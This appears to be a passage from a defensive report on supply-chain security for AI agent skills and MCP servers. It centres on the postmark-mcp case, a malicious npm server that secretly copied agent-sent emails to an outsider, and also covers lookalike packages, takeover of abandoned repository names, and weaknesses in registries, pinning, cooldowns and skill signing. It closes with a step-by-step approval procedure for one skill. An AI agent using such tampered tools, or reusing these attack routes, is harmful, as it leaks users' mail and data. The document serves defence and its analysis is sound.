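npm checked only that phanpak had the right to publish postmark-mcp. He had claimed the name first, because Postmark had not yet published its own server on npm. Checking his identity would not have helped, since he apparently made no secret of it. Users needed to know whether he had any connection with Postmark.

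The official MCP Registry is a public list of MCP servers that is still in preview. According to Model Context Protocol's documentation, each server's name begins with a GitHub account or web domain that the publisher has proved they control. Someone who logs in to GitHub as phanpak may use names that begin with `io.github.phanpak/`. To use `com.postmarkapp/`, a publisher must prove they control postmarkapp.com. They create a pair of cryptographic keys and put the public one in the domain's DNS settings or in a file on its website. The publishing tool then signs the current time with the private key, and the registry checks the signature. Only an owner of a GitHub organisation can publish under its name, so an ordinary member cannot overwrite the organisation's servers.

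The registry stores only descriptions of software, so it also has to check that a publisher controls the package they list. Model Context Protocol's *MCP Registry Supported Package Types* explains that an npm package must contain the server's registry name in a field called `mcpName`. Only someone who can publish the package can add that field, which prevents a stranger from listing Postmark's package as their own.

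Until May 2026, the registry skipped the equivalent check for container images if the service hosting the image refused its request because of rate limits, according to OSV's *CVE-2026-45781* (2026). The registry accepted the listing anyway, so a publisher could claim someone else's image.

If phanpak had listed postmark-mcp in the registry, its name there would have begun with `io.github.phanpak/`, and a careful user would have seen that Postmark was not the publisher. That alone would not have proved that anything was wrong, because honest developers also write tools for services they don't own. Versions 1.0.15 and 1.0.16 would have had the same verified name. Someone who installed the package directly from npm would never have seen its registry name.

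For remote servers, the registry verifies the name but not who controls the server's web address. According to the Model Context Protocol's guide to remote servers, a publisher who controls example.com can list a server called `com.example/weather` that runs on a different domain.

Verified names suit skills well because they work the same way for text and code. But when an agent chooses the skill, software has to enforce the check, for example with a list of approved publishers.

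Attackers still use lookalike names for agent tools. In June 2026, someone published an npm package called mcp-server-postgres, imitating the official Postgres server's scoped package name. OSV's *MAL-2026-5481* (2026) records that the package sent details of the user's machine to an outside server during installation. npm 12 blocks install scripts by default, but that would not have stopped postmark-mcp, which did nothing harmful until an agent sent an email.

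### Provenance and abandoned repositories

Provenance should be easier to check for a skill than for a package. A skill usually needs no build, so a reviewer can compare the installed folder with the source repository file by file. The reviewer still has to know which repository to expect. A provenance record for postmark-mcp could have accurately pointed to a repository belonging to phanpak, but comparing the package with Postmark's own repository would have exposed the new line.

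A correct repository address can later lead to someone else's code. Holzbauer and colleagues found that Skills.sh and SkillsDirectory mostly act as indexes. Their command-line tools download each skill from its author's GitHub repository. If the author renames their account, someone else can take over the old address and supply the skill to everyone who installs it from the catalogue. npm's trusted publishing was open to the same kind of takeover before October 2026.

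The researchers looked for exposed skills by registering abandoned account names and entering the old repository names on GitHub, without creating the repositories, to see whether an attacker could have done so. Seven repository names were available, and 121 listed skills depended on them. The most popular of these skills had 2,032 downloads, but the median was 25. The researchers tested only repositories with at least five stars, so the total is probably higher. They kept the account names so that no one else could use them, and did not report any actual hijacking.

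ClawHub avoids this problem by hosting the files itself. Holzbauer and colleagues recommend that other catalogues also host an unchangeable snapshot of each skill and retire the names of abandoned projects. Snapshots would also make catalogues more reliable, since 21,800 of the listed skills had disappeared from their repositories when the researchers tried to download them. A snapshot would not have stopped phanpak, who released his malicious version through the normal release process.

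The team also found working credentials in published skills, including keys for AI services that charge by use. They report 12 credentials, but their itemised list adds up to 14. ClawHub's API also revealed the email addresses behind publishers' GitHub accounts, which would help anyone planning an attack like the one on the axios maintainer.

The study also shows why a reviewer should look beyond the skill's own folder. Scanners flagged skills in 2,887 cases, but only 15 still looked suspicious after an automated comparison with the surrounding project. The comparison costs about one US cent per skill, but a copied project can pass it. For example, postmark-mcp was a nearly exact copy of a real email tool, so its code would have fitted its stated purpose well.

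### Exact pins

Pinning an exact version works for a skill's text as well as for its scripts. A company that had pinned postmark-mcp to 1.0.15 would not have received the malicious line, but it would still have been running an impostor's software and would have been at risk the next time someone updated the pin.

Some catalogues already pin agent tools. Since December 2025, Docker (2025) has tied every MCP server it builds for its catalogue to a specific commit, so anyone can trace a server to its exact source code.

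To cover what a skill fetches later, a company should copy outside instructions into the skill's folder and pin any packages the skill needs. It can't do this with a remote tool. If phanpak had run postmark-mcp as a remote service, he could have added the same line on his own server, and Koi would have had no version 1.0.16 to examine.

*Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, a 2026 research proposal, would give each agent a certificate containing hashes of its tools, and the agent would lose access if any of them changed. The hash covers the source code of an open-source tool, but for a closed tool it can cover only the public description, such as the name, version and list of operations. This limits the value of pinning remote tools, because an operator can change what a closed tool does without changing its description.

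### Cooldowns

A seven-day cooldown would have kept out nearly all the well-documented malicious packages, but it might have failed against postmark-mcp. The wait for version 1.0.16 would have ended on 24 September, a day before Koi published its report. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025) dates the official malware record to 26 September. Nobody has published the deletion date, so phanpak may have deleted the package before the wait ended. A ten-day cooldown would have kept version 1.0.16 out.

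The malicious line caused no errors and ran only when an agent sent an email, so users had little reason to notice it. Koi says its software flagged the new version immediately, but that helped only Koi's customers until the company told everyone else.

A company could also set a minimum age for the package itself. postmark-mcp was two days old when it turned malicious, and requiring packages to be at least three months old would have kept out every version. The rule would also delay useful tools, since most tools in this field are new.

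Cooldowns are harder to apply to skills because many come directly from a GitHub branch and have no release date. Commit dates are unsafe to use instead because the author can set them to anything, so the company has to start the cooldown on the day its own system first detected that version. With a remote tool, the company has no date from which to start a cooldown.

### Signed skills

NVIDIA's scheme for signing its own skills is the most developed one in use. By June 2026, its public catalogue had 110 skills, each with a signature file, for 24 products. The signature covers every file in the skill's folder, so users can check a skill wherever they downloaded it from. When NVIDIA announced the scheme in May, it described the signing as a public experiment.

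NVIDIA scans each skill before signing it and tests whether the skill improves an agent's work by having agents attempt the same tasks with and without it (NVIDIA, *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills*). This test is sensible because a skill can make an agent worse without being malicious. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a benchmark in which carefully chosen skills raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while skills that the agents wrote themselves lowered them by 1.3 points.

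NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* states plainly that signing "does not prove a skill is safe". It shows that the skill is the one NVIDIA signed. Users also have to check the signature correctly, and three details make that less likely:

- The catalogue's quick-start instructions install skills with one command and leave the signature check as a separate step.
- The catalogue's sample command for checking a signature ignores unsigned files. An attacker could add a file to the folder and still pass the check, and a signed script might then load that file. NVIDIA's own guide recommends the strict version for production use.
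- The guide tells users to download the certificate for checking signatures from the same GitHub repository as the skills. Someone who took over that repository could replace both. A company should keep its own copy of the certificate.

Other signing schemes are still proposals. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) lists a system like Sigstore for skill registries as future work. *InterSAGE* (2026) would attach signed credentials to each skill and tie those credentials to the agent that uses the skill. The paper presents this scheme as a way to prevent attacks like ClawHavoc, but the ClawHavoc attackers published from their own accounts and could have signed their skills too. The signatures would have helped only if a trusted body had refused to endorse those skills.

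*Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes that skill authors sign a list of what a skill may do, and that software prove the skill cannot do anything else. A malicious author would then have to declare the harmful ability publicly. This would work against a weather skill that reads passwords, but it would not have worked against postmark-mcp, because its list would have included "send email" both before and after the malicious change.

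*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (2026) describes checks on what a skill actually does, using a design taken from enclawed, a working open-source framework. A person must approve every irreversible action by an unverified skill. For postmark-mcp, the approval request would presumably have shown only the recipient the agent had chosen, because the tool added the hidden one afterwards. But the paper also requires every effect on the outside world to match an approved log entry. The hidden copies would have broken that rule, and comparing the log with Postmark's delivery records would have revealed them.

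### An approval procedure for one skill

Suppose the shipping company wants a skill called tide-alerts from the repository harbour/tide-alerts. It tells an agent to read the day's tide table on a website, write a warning and email it to ships' captains through an MCP server for Postmark. The company could handle the request like this:

1. An employee requests the skill and explains what it is for. The agent may suggest skills but cannot install them.
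2. A reviewer looks for links to the skill on harbour's own website, and for the MCP server in Postmark's documentation. Search results in a catalogue do not count as evidence of who made either one.
3. The reviewer copies the whole folder at one commit into the company's repository. If the publisher signs its skills, the reviewer runs the strict check with a certificate the company already holds.
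4. The reviewer lists everything the skill fetches while it runs. The MCP server gets an exact version and comes through the internal registry. Any outside instructions go into the folder, where the reviewer can read them. The tide table has to stay online because it changes daily, so the agent gets access to that one site and no others it doesn't need.
5. The reviewer reads every file, including the plain text, and asks whether each instruction and permission serves the skill's purpose. A scanner can raise concerns but cannot approve the skill.
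6. The reviewer runs the skill in an isolated environment with a test email account, then checks Postmark's records to see who received the messages.
7. The company waits until seven days after its systems first saw this version.
8. A second employee approves the entry in the company's catalogue, for use only in the agent product that the reviewer tested.
9. For each update, the reviewer compares the new files with the approved ones, then repeats the checks on fetched content, the test run and the wait. The company keeps a record of which machines have the skill so that it can remove a bad version from all of them.

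Commercial products can enforce parts of this. JFrog's *Security and Validation* describes an internal registry for MCP servers in which administrators approve each server and can limit which of its tools an agent may use. Limiting the tools would not have helped with postmark-mcp, because people installed it to send email.

Attacks on agent tools and experiments with skills directly support several of the steps. Agents readily chose skills described with unsupported claims, so a person should make the request. The postmark-mcp attack shows why the reviewer should start from the service's own documentation, compare each update with the last version and check where test emails go. An attacker could evade the email test by waiting a few weeks before adding the hidden recipient. The ClawHub skill money-radar shows why the reviewer has to look at fetched content, and the scanners' mistakes show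 why a person has to read the text.

The waiting period, the signature check and the second approver are supported only by analogy with packages. A seven-day wait might have been too short in the one agent-tool case with known dates. There is no published case of a signature catching an altered skill. The case for a second approver comes from compromises such as those of axios and Nx Console, where one stolen account was enough to publish. Copying the skill at a fixed commit has slightly better support, because Holzbauer and colleagues found skills that an attacker could have replaced, but nobody has reported such an attack.
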